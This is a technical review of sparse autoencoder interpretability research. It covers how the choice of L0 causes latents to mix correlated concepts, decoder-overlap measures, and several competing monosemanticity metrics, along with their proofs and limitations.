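Researchers usually treat the choice of an SAE's L0 as a trade-off, in which a lower L0 gives a sparser description of each input but a less accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that some values are wrong. They define the true L0 as the average number of concepts present in an input. An SAE with an L0 below this doesn't have enough active latents to represent each concept separately, so it can reduce its error by mixing concepts that tend to occur together into one latent.

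They consider this a form of feature hedging, a fault that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) described in *Feature Hedging* for SAEs with too few latents in total. If the concepts are correlated, such an SAE merges parts of them into the same latents, and the problem gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Both faults occur because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and mixed latents reconstruct the input better than clean ones.

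A proof with two concepts shows how this happens. Their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept has strength 1 when present. Concept 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both concepts occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. The average input therefore contains 1.2 concepts, but the SAE can activate only one latent at a time. Its second latent points along $f_2$, and its first points along

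$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

The first latent represents only one concept when $\alpha = 1$ and mixes the two concepts when $\alpha$ is smaller. The SAE reconstructs an input by projecting it onto the active latent, and the loss is the squared length of the remainder.

The clean latent rebuilds concept 1 perfectly when it occurs alone. When both concepts occur, it misses concept 2 completely, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. For other values of $\alpha$ above 0.5 it is

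$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\alpha)] = \frac{0.4\,(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.4\,(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the error is 0.308 when concept 1 occurs alone and 0.077 when both concepts occur, so the expected loss is only 0.154. The minimum is 0.153, at $\alpha \approx 0.62$. The mixed latent does slightly worse when concept 1 occurs alone and much better when both occur.

This example fixes the second latent at $f_2$, but in real training both latents can move. The loss can then fall to zero, with one latent along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1 + f_2$. The second latent then mixes the concepts, so the conclusion still holds. The example is also extreme because concept 2 never occurs alone.

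A second theorem covers any number of perpendicular concepts. If some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can activate, tilting one latent slightly towards a concept that the SAE sometimes leaves out lowers the expected error. So the correct dictionary (the set of decoder directions) is not a local minimum of the loss, and gradient descent moves away from it even when training starts there.

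### Toy models with a known answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first toy model has five concepts with perpendicular directions. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One concept has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four mutually uncorrelated concepts each picked up a component of the fifth concept's direction, but none of one another's. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the latents picked up a negative component instead, and when there was no correlation, the directions did not mix.

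Negative components matter because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" just because the two rarely appear in the same text.

The second theorem predicts a positive component for any two concepts that sometimes occur together, even if less often than chance, so it does not explain the negative components. This is probably because the theorem assumes an SAE without biases. A trained SAE has a decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of whatever the active latents leave out. Mixing in a missing concept then helps only if that concept is more or less common than usual when the latent fires, so the component has the same sign as the correlation.

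The larger toy model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned the correct directions. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected. The researchers also built an SAE from the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would favor the wrong one.

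Starting with L0 too low also caused errors that remained after training. When L0 began at 20 and moved gradually to 11, the SAE found the correct directions, but when it began at 2, many latents were still wrong at the end.

Another toy experiment shows that low reconstruction error can also mislead when L0 is too high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a small network that represented 22 concepts well in eight dimensions. A concept's direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The SAEs recovered all 22 directions with four active latents per input but only 11% of them with 13, even though reconstruction error was 34 times lower with 13.

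These toy models are tiny compared with a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test, with artificial activations generated from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts are correlated, and some can occur only when a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Making the correlations stronger improved the SAEs' reconstructions but made their latents slightly worse at detecting individual concepts, as one would expect if the SAEs were mixing them. Detection was measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of a concept's occurrences that it catches) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs scored about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with labels on the same activations scored 0.97. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

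### From mixed latents to overlapping directions

In a real language model nobody knows the true concept directions, so researchers need a sign of mixing they can measure in the SAE itself. If many latents pick up part of the same concept, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use $c_{dec}$, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. They take the absolute value because positive and negative components both indicate mixing. In the two-concept example, the cosine between the latents is 0 when the first latent is clean and 0.53 at the $\alpha$ that minimises the loss.

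The justification in their appendix compares two SAEs. In the clean one, each latent $i$ points along its own concept direction $f_i$. In the mixed one, the decoder directions $w_i$ also contain some amount $\gamma_i$ of a common concept $g$:

$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

If all the concept directions are perpendicular, every cosine in the clean SAE is zero. In the mixed SAE, every term in the dot product of two latents is zero except the one from $g$, so their cosine is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. As long as at least two latents contain some of $g$, $c_{dec}$ is higher for the mixed SAE.

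The increase depends on how many latents are mixed. If each of 100 latents has $\gamma = 0.3$, $c_{dec}$ is 0.09. If only ten of them do, 45 of the 4,950 pairs overlap and $c_{dec}$ is 0.0008. The measure is therefore suited to detecting the fault caused by a low L0, which affected every latent in the larger toy model, but it could easily miss a fault in a few latents. The proof also assumes that the true concept directions do not overlap, and it covers only the case where several latents share the same extra concept.

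The toy results agree with this reasoning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, with five random seeds at each L0. $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, gave a similar result. When they represented the 50 concepts in only 40 dimensions, so that the true directions had to overlap, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

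They also trained SAEs with only 25 latents for the 50 concepts. $c_{dec}$ was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts an input contains on average. The latents were cleaner at this L0 than at the others, but they still contained parts of the remaining concepts because the SAE was too narrow. A minimum in $c_{dec}$ can thus identify the best L0 for a given width even when many latents are not monosemantic.

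### How much overlap is unavoidable

An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation space has dimensions, so its decoder directions cannot all be perpendicular. The Welch bound, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) discuss in *Superposition Without Interference?*, gives a minimum for the overlap. For $h$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \geq \frac{1}{m}$$

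To see why, let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions. The sum of the squared dot products equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. Those eigenvalues add up to $h$, because each direction has length 1, and at most $m$ of them are above zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when $m$ of them equal $h/m$ and the rest are zero, which gives $h^2/m$.

The double sum includes each direction's product with itself, which is always 1. Removing these $h$ terms gives a minimum for the average squared cosine between different directions:

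$$\frac{h - m}{m(h-1)}$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2b, which has 2,304 dimensions. The minimum average squared cosine is then 30,464 / (2,304 × 32,767), or about 0.0004, which gives a minimum root-mean-square cosine of about 0.020. Randomly chosen directions are close to this minimum, with a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.021.

The floor of 0.020 does not apply directly to $c_{dec}$, which averages absolute values instead of squares. For random directions in this space, $c_{dec}$ is about 0.017, but it can be far lower in a useless dictionary. For example, in a dictionary that repeated each of 2,304 perpendicular directions about 14 times, nearly all pairs would have a cosine of 0 and a few would have a cosine of 1. The root-mean-square cosine would still be about 0.020, but $c_{dec}$ would be only 0.0004.

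The value of $c_{dec}$ is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It also depends on the size of the model. Random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small give about 0.029, which is higher than the value for random directions in Gemma, but they are no more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid these problems by training SAEs with the same number of latents on the same activations, at different values of L0, and comparing them. A rise in $c_{dec}$ within such a series cannot come from a change in the model or the data.

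By the same calculation, if two latents each contain an amount $\gamma$ of a shared concept, the cosine between them increases by $\gamma^2$, which exceeds the typical random cosine of 0.02 only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.14. If every latent had $\gamma = 0.1$ and the directions were otherwise random, $c_{dec}$ would rise only from about 0.017 to 0.018. Systematic mixing therefore outweighs the random overlap only when the mixing is fairly strong, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that it typically does so.

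### Near-orthogonality as a general standard

Other researchers use low overlap as a standard for any good SAE. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, credit the idea to a 2024 essay by Demian Till. Till argued that one can break up an activation vector in infinitely many ways, so an SAE without nearly perpendicular directions may fail to find the true concepts.

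Lee and colleagues measure the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions instead of the average. They compare it with a limit of $\sqrt{20 \ln h / m}$, derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about reducing the number of dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between points. For an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b, the limit is 0.30. Published SAEs often exceed their limits, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the decoders of these SAEs can be highly unreliable.

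That conclusion goes too far because the lemma shows only that this many directions can fit into the space with little overlap, not that a language model arranges its concepts this way. A single pair of latents for closely related concepts could also exceed the limit while hardly changing $c_{dec}$, so the two measures can give conflicting results for the same SAE.

Lee and colleagues also object that decoder cosines ignore the inputs, and they propose a measure based on activations. If an SAE with perpendicular, unit-length decoder directions rebuilt its input $x$ exactly, the length of $x$ would equal the length of the list of latent activations $a$. Any difference between the lengths implies some overlap, and they show that the largest cosine must be at least

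$$\frac{\big|\,\|x\|^2 - \|a\|^2\,\big|}{(h-1)\,\|a\|^2}$$

This gives only a lower bound for each input, because positive and negative overlaps between the active latents can cancel. The lengths then agree even when the directions are far from perpendicular.

Miller and colleagues give two other reasons to care about overlap. The first is that low overlap can guarantee a unique description of an activation vector. If the largest absolute cosine between any two directions is $\mu_{max}$, then no vector has two different exact descriptions that each use at most $K$ latents, provided that

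$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu_{max}}\right)$$

For the Gemma SAEs, the largest cosine must be at least 0.020, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions with at most 25 active latents. Descriptions with more may still be unique.

The second reason concerns interventions, in which researchers change one latent's activation to alter the model's behaviour. Under a linear model, Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the unintended effects, and this limit rises with the average squared cosine between decoder directions. They also train SAEs with a penalty on this overlap, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso only measure it.

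### Language models and sparse probing

In their main language model experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, with three random seeds for each L0. They did not know the true L0, so they compared $c_{dec}$ with sparse probing scores, using latents instead of neurons. In each of the benchmark's more than 100 tasks, a simple classifier predicts a label from only a few latents. A high score suggests that those latents carry the concept in a usable form.

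In Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. In layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the "elbow" where $c_{dec}$ starts to rise as L0 decreases was at an L0 of about 200, and sparse-probing scores also peaked there.

The researchers also trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, using one billion tokens for each. $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. A low L0 gave a high $c_{dec}$ and poor probing scores for both. At high L0, $c_{dec}$ rose much less for JumpReLU SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs also did much better at probing.

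This agreement supports using $c_{dec}$ to detect an L0 that is too low, but it is weaker evidence that $c_{dec}$ can find the best L0. The toy models supported choosing the lowest point of the curve, but in layer 5 of Gemma the result matches probing only if the elbow is chosen instead. Locating the elbow is partly a matter of judgement, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not give a formula for it.

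There may also be no single best L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activation vectors onto the decoder directions of the layer-12 SAEs and plotted how strong the projections were. With little mixing, most projections should be close to zero. The projections were widely spread at an L0 of 10 or 2,000 and much closer to zero at 200. At 750 most were closer still, but a separate group of large projections appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. An average over all pairs of latents would hide this difference.

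Sparse probing is an imperfect check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested it on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where one can measure how closely decoder directions match the true ones. When the classifier detected a single concept from four latents, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and this match was 0.76. It fell to 0.49 with 16 latents, the number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for layer 12 of Gemma. At that setting, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although the average cosine between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. For combinations of two or three concepts, the correlation was higher with 16 latents, at 0.87.

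Sparse probing also does not penalise a latent for firing too often, because the classifier can learn its own threshold. A latent that responds weakly to many unrelated inputs could still help the classifier if it responds strongly to the right ones, which is a serious limitation for measuring monosemanticity. A classifier that uses 16 latents can also succeed when no single latent represents the concept.

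Chanin nevertheless found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable SAE benchmark in the audit. Repeating it on the same SAE with different random seeds changed the score by only about 0.2%. But the audit also cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. Random directions overlap very little, so a low $c_{dec}$ would not distinguish a trained SAE from these baselines either. Both measures are more useful for comparing trained SAEs than for showing that any one of them has found real concepts.

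Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that $c_{dec}$ is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the exact optimum, and that it agrees less well with probing at high L0. They tested only a few layers and recommend using it alongside other evaluations where possible. They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training by following $c_{dec}$. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models, partly because the curve is flat near the best value.

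Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100, while their results for layer 12 of Gemma suggest that the right value there is about 200 to 250. The right value varies with the model, the layer and the number of latents, so this does not prove that all these SAEs are faulty. They see the strongest case for $c_{dec}$ in fields such as biology and chemistry, where researchers train SAEs on specialised models but may have no labelled data for probing. In those cases, it may be the only practical way to tell whether L0 is too low.

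## The case for measuring one unit against one concept directly

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes five tests researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic, and a unit can pass one and fail another. They check whether the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has behaviour that fits a short description, plays a single causal role in the model, and is hard to split into smaller components.

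According to the paper, a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. On this view, a latent that fires only on French text would not be monosemantic if the model used it for two separate purposes.

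A correlation only compares a unit with other units in its layer, which none of the five tests does. Suppose we record a layer's activations on a million tokens and then shuffle which token each activation vector belongs to. Every unit correlation stays the same, because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the sums. The average input similarity also stays the same, and direction overlap doesn't involve inputs. But a unit that responded only to Arabic script now responds to a random collection of tokens. So these three quantities, even together, cannot prove that a unit stands for one concept. They could still track monosemanticity in practice, since trained networks do not assign activations to tokens at random.

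### Monosemanticity and redundancy

Yan and colleagues themselves define monosemantic neurons by a one-to-one relation with features of the input. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) split such a relation into monosemanticity, where each unit stands for only one concept, and non-redundancy, where each concept has only one unit. An SAE with two identical latents for Arabic script can be monosemantic, but it is redundant. If a single latent fires on both Arabic script and HTTP requests, and no other latent represents either, the SAE has no redundancy for these concepts but isn't monosemantic.

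Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7. A decoder cosine compares two latents without reference to any concept, so it measures whether they write similar things, not whether either one stands for a single concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's $c_{dec}$ can still detect polysemanticity because, in the fault they study, many latents absorb part of the same concept and so become partly redundant.

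It makes sense to look for redundancy in the SAE's decoder rather than its encoder, which determines when each latent fires. If two latents had the same encoder weights and bias, they would always fire together with equal strength. The SAE could then replace them with one latent whose decoder direction is the sum of theirs, and get the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. Training therefore discourages duplicate encoders, but this pressure doesn't apply to two latents that write the same direction at different times.

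Zhang and Wang tested whether decoder overlap reflects meaning by having a language model explain latents based on the text that activated them most. They converted the explanations into vectors and compared 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs. Latents with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

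The correlation moderately supports using decoder overlap to find latents with similar meanings, especially as errors in the explanations would weaken it. But it doesn't show whether either latent in a pair is monosemantic, because two latents that mix the same two concepts would also have similar directions and similar explanations.

### Testing an explanation by ranking examples

Zhang and Wang measure monosemanticity itself with a separate test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), which checks how well a written explanation predicts a latent's behaviour on new text.

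Many such tests ask only whether the latent fires, which can go wrong when the latent is rare. In their example, a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but fires on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so an explanation that covers only Socrates gets a perfect score by predicting that the latent never fires. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by including excerpts that activate the latent. But a yes-or-no test still ignores how strongly the latent fires, which DAME takes into account as follows:

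1. Calculate each latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. Sort the latents into four equal groups by dominance and sample 20 from each, leaving out latents that fire too rarely to test.
2. Show a language model the 20 sequences that activate the latent most, and ask for a one-sentence explanation.
3. Take one new sequence each from the latent's high, medium and low activations. Give a language model the explanation and ask it to rank the three by activation.
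4. Repeat this for 20 sets of three. The latent's score is the share of sets that the model ranks in exactly the right order.

Guessing would score about 17%, because three examples have six possible orders. In a test on 80 artificial latents, DAME always ranked the correct explanation above one that swapped the high and medium activations. The yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22 of the 80, which is unsurprising because the two explanations differed only in how strongly the latent fires, not in when it fires.

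A high DAME score does not prove that a latent is monosemantic. The explanation "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" could predict a latent's activations very well, even though it combines two unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their test measures how well an explanation predicts a latent's behaviour and does not count the concepts behind that behaviour.

### Dominant latents score lower and overlap more

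Zhang and Wang applied these measures to more than 600 SAEs, sampling over 28,000 latents. On average, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on DAME and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the SAEs.

The gap is small, but dominant latents contribute a disproportionate share of what an SAE represents. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often, out of thousands, supply 7.8% of the activation on an input. The gap also varies by type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter 69.9%, while JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference. In SAEs for the larger Qwen3 language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, dominant latents scored lower in only 42% to 50% of cases, no more often than chance.

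In the median SAE, dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. This gives the proxy some support, because the group with lower monosemanticity scores also had more direction overlap. But a comparison between groups can't show that the redundant latents are the polysemantic ones. Some dominant latents may be clean duplicates, while others may mix concepts and have no close partner.

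### Latents that share a direction but fire apart

Some redundant latents are cases of what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, where two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might split colour between two latents that fire in different kinds of sentence. Someone who traces the model's output back to one of these latents would then attribute the output to the context as well as to colour.

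Two latents can have similar decoder directions but rarely fire together, so direction overlap and co-firing can give very different results for the same pair. In an SAE with 65,536 latents trained on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74. On the test text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

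To see whether the two latents also have similar effects, the researchers added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent fired. They used 18 prompts, such as "The organization has one clear", and measured the change in the score for "aim" as the next word. The score rose by an average of 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other. Both increases were larger than those from unrelated directions of the same length. The two latents therefore respond to different contexts but raise the score for the same word in these prompts.

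Sharding seems to be fairly uncommon. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, 21.5% fire at largely separate positions, while 29.9% fire at nearly the same ones. Separate firing alone does not distinguish these pairs, because 80% of the comparison pairs with low decoder overlap also fire separately. When Zhang and Wang also required clearly different encoders, only about 3% of redundant pairs qualified.

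Each shard can be easy to interpret on its own. In another pair, one latent fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, but each latent is monosemantic if plural and singular pronouns count as separate concepts. Treating the latents as redundant means choosing the broader concept of a third-person pronoun.

### Comparing the inputs that activate a unit

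For image models, a direct measure can do without written explanations. In 2025, Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity Score, which is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. They pass the images through a separate image encoder and calculate the cosine $s_{nm}$ between the resulting vectors for every pair of images. For each unit $k$, they rescale its activations to run from 0 to 1, written $\tilde{a}_{nk}$, and take a weighted average of the similarities:

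$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_{nk}\,\tilde{a}_{mk}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_{nk}\,\tilde{a}_{mk}}$$

Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A unit that fires only on the parrots, at full strength, scores 0.9. If it also fires on the ruler at half strength, each parrot-ruler pair gets a weight of 0.5 and the score falls to 0.5. If it fires on the ruler at full strength, the score falls to 0.37.

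For this score, Pach and colleagues use an outside encoder to measure how similar the inputs that activate one unit are, and they treat high similarity as a good sign. Yan and colleagues treat high similarity as a bad sign, but they measure it between a model's own activation vectors across randomly chosen texts.

The MonoSemanticity Score has the advantage of having been tested against human judgement. Participants saw the images for two units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, their majority answer matched the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was only 56.6% when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1, but reached 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can therefore identify large differences, but is hardly better than chance at ranking units with similar scores.

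Using this score, Pach and colleagues found SAE latents far more monosemantic than the neurons of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In the layers they examined, no neuron scored above 0.01, while the best latents in SAEs of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In one comparison at equal width, about 90% of latents scored higher than the neurons.

Some of this difference probably comes from the formula. A neuron in these layers activates somewhat on every image, so most pairs of images get a substantial weight after rescaling. The score then approaches the average similarity between all images, even if the neuron's strongest examples have a lot in common. A latent that is zero on most images does not have this problem.

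The score also depends on the choice of encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and only 0.07 in DINOv3. A unit that fires on images at random would score about 0.52 with CLIP and about 0.07 with DINOv3, although it is equally meaningless in both cases. The actual scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. This is the problem of uncentred similarity again, and subtracting the average vector before taking cosines should reduce it.

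Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), uses no outside encoder. It counts a latent as active on an image if the latent's activation is above its average in the training data. To score a latent, TMS takes pairs of images that activate it. For each pair, it divides the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one. If two images each have four active latents and share three, the result is 3/5, or 0.6. The latent's score is the average over up to 1,000 pairs.

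TMS agreed fairly well with the MonoSemanticity Score when DINOv3 was the encoder, with correlations above 0.75 in most of the SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The researchers also deleted the latents that mattered most for recognising a class of image and measured how much accuracy fell. They expected larger falls in SAEs with monosemantic latents. When they deleted four latents from the CLIP SAEs, the fall in accuracy correlated more strongly with average TMS (0.86) than with the average MonoSemanticity Score (0.65). For BLIP2, it correlated more strongly with the MonoSemanticity Score (0.75) than with TMS (0.62).

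But TMS is direct only in a limited sense. It uses only the SAE's activations, so shuffling the images would not change it, just as shuffling does not change unit correlation. TMS also gives higher scores to latents that fire together, which a decorrelation penalty would discourage. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to score well because latents for beaks and feathers often fire with it. A latent for the colour red, which occurs in many kinds of scenes, could score poorly even if it never fires on anything else. If every latent fired on every image, they would all get a perfect score. To guard against such cases, the researchers recommend also checking how much the activating images vary in the original model's representation.

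### Direct measures are proxies too

A defender of feature correlation can reply that these tests do not observe concepts either. DAME depends on the model that writes the explanation and the model that judges it. Zhang and Wang tried two models in each role on six SAEs and calculated how many percentage points lower the dominant latents scored:

| Model that explains | Judged by Mistral-7B | Judged by GPT-5.6 Sol |
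|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3 | 18.8 |

The dominant latents scored lower on average in every combination, but the size of the gap varied almost sixfold. Whether a gap appears at all can also depend on the test. On two other SAEs, DAME measured gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, while a yes-or-no test on the same latents showed almost none.

Even when the true concepts are known, different measures of monosemanticity can disagree. Zhang and Wang also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts. They compared each latent's correlation with its best-matching concept to its correlation with the second best. The difference was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 SAEs, which suggests that these latents are less monosemantic. But dominant latents also had a higher average correlation with their best match, at 0.45 against 0.27 for the rest,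 so the best match alone would have ranked them as more monosemantic.

The set of concepts can also be too coarse. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image classifiers with a penalty that makes neighbouring units have similar weights. They measured monosemanticity by how unevenly a neuron's activation is spread over 100 image classes:

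$$M = \frac{H_{max} - H}{H_{max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the neuron's activation over the classes, and $H_{max}$ is its value when the activation is equal across all classes. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten classes scores 0.5, whether or not the ten share a visual property such as stripes.

The penalty left the average score almost unchanged, at 0.236 compared with 0.234, but its causal effects were clearer. Ranka and colleagues took the 16 neurons most active for a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into an image of another. Without the penalty, this changed the model's output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random neurons did. With the strongest penalty, it changed the output 2.79 times as much. They acknowledge that the classes may be too coarse to capture neurons for textures or parts of objects.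 The causal test also copied activations for groups of neurons, so it doesn't show that any single neuron became more monosemantic.

These problems make direct scores uncertain, but direct scores are still better measures of monosemanticity than correlation. Each one involves some claim about what activates a unit, and researchers can correct that claim by changing the explainer, using finer concepts or comparing the score with human judgement. A correlation between units involves no such claim, so it can't be corrected in this way. It can still be useful if it predicts direct scores well, so the strongest argument for it would be a comparison across many SAEs showing that it does.

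### Stability as a rival proxy

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, using a proxy they call "stability". They calculate it within a single SAE, from direction overlap and the number of active latents. Despite its name, it does not measure whether latents reappear when the SAE is retrained. Failure to reappear is a real concern, and Zhang and Wang cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their latents.

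The calculation starts from the uniqueness guarantee that Miller and colleagues discuss, written as a limit on the largest overlap $\mu$ when at most $K$ latents are active:

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

Real SAEs rarely meet this condition for every pair of latents and every input, so Hu and colleagues relax it. They take the $q$-quantile of the overlap across pairs and the $q$-quantile of the number of active latents across inputs. Stability is the largest $q$ for which these two values satisfy the condition. They also adjust the cosine for how the directions are spread through the space.

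The monosemanticity score is the share of inputs activating a latent that fit a single common concept. It was measured on ten latents sampled at each place in a model, with up to ten inputs per latent. A language model judged the text inputs, with some manual checks, and people judged the images. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and type of SAE, stability and monosemanticity had a Spearman correlation of 0.71. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

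This is the most direct evidence so far that a measure based partly on overlap tracks monosemanticity from one SAE to another. However, the number of active latents may explain much of the result. TopK SAEs with 50 active latents need overlaps below 1/99, or about 0.010. In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, about 37% of pairs of random directions would meet this limit. The TopK SAEs had an average stability of 39% to 42%, so unusual overlap isn't needed to explain their low stability. With five active latents, the limit would be 0.11, which nearly all random pairs would meet. An SAE could therefore look very stable because its L0 is too low, which is the fault that $c_{dec}$ detects.

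The monosemanticity score may also be biased towards SAEs with few active latents. If a latent fires on only one or two of the available inputs, those inputs are likely to fit a single concept. Such latents should be more common when fewer latents are active at a time, so the score would correlate with stability even if overlap played no part.

Hu and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for monosemanticity that units can be told apart, because a distinct unit may still not match any human concept. They compared their most stable latents with 2,135 categories from HowNet, a database of word meanings. Only about 1% of the categories could be recovered with a single latent, and most needed more than six, often from different layers. They conclude that their latents generally represent finer distinctions than the HowNet categories do.

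## Can uncorrelated units still be polysemantic?

Low correlation is not sufficient for monosemanticity, because units can be exactly uncorrelated and still respond to several concepts. The main theoretical argument for a link between the two is a derivation by Yan and colleagues. It contains an error, but correcting the error does not make low correlation sufficient.

### Checking the derivation

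In the linear model $Z = WX$ that Yan and colleagues use, each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each column of $X$ lists the strengths of the concepts in one input. From $W^\top W = D$, where $D$ is diagonal, and $X^\top X = I$, they conclude that $Z^\top Z = D$. But the assumptions give only

$$Z^\top Z = X^\top W^\top W X = X^\top D X$$

The two factors of $X$ would cancel if they stood next to each other, but $D$ is between them.

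An example with two concepts and two inputs shows the problem. Let the concept directions be (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that $D$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and let $X$ be a rotation by 45 degrees:

$$X = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top D X = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both assumptions hold, but the result is not diagonal. The normalised correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the decorrelation penalty would be 0.72, even though each unit in this example reads a single concept.

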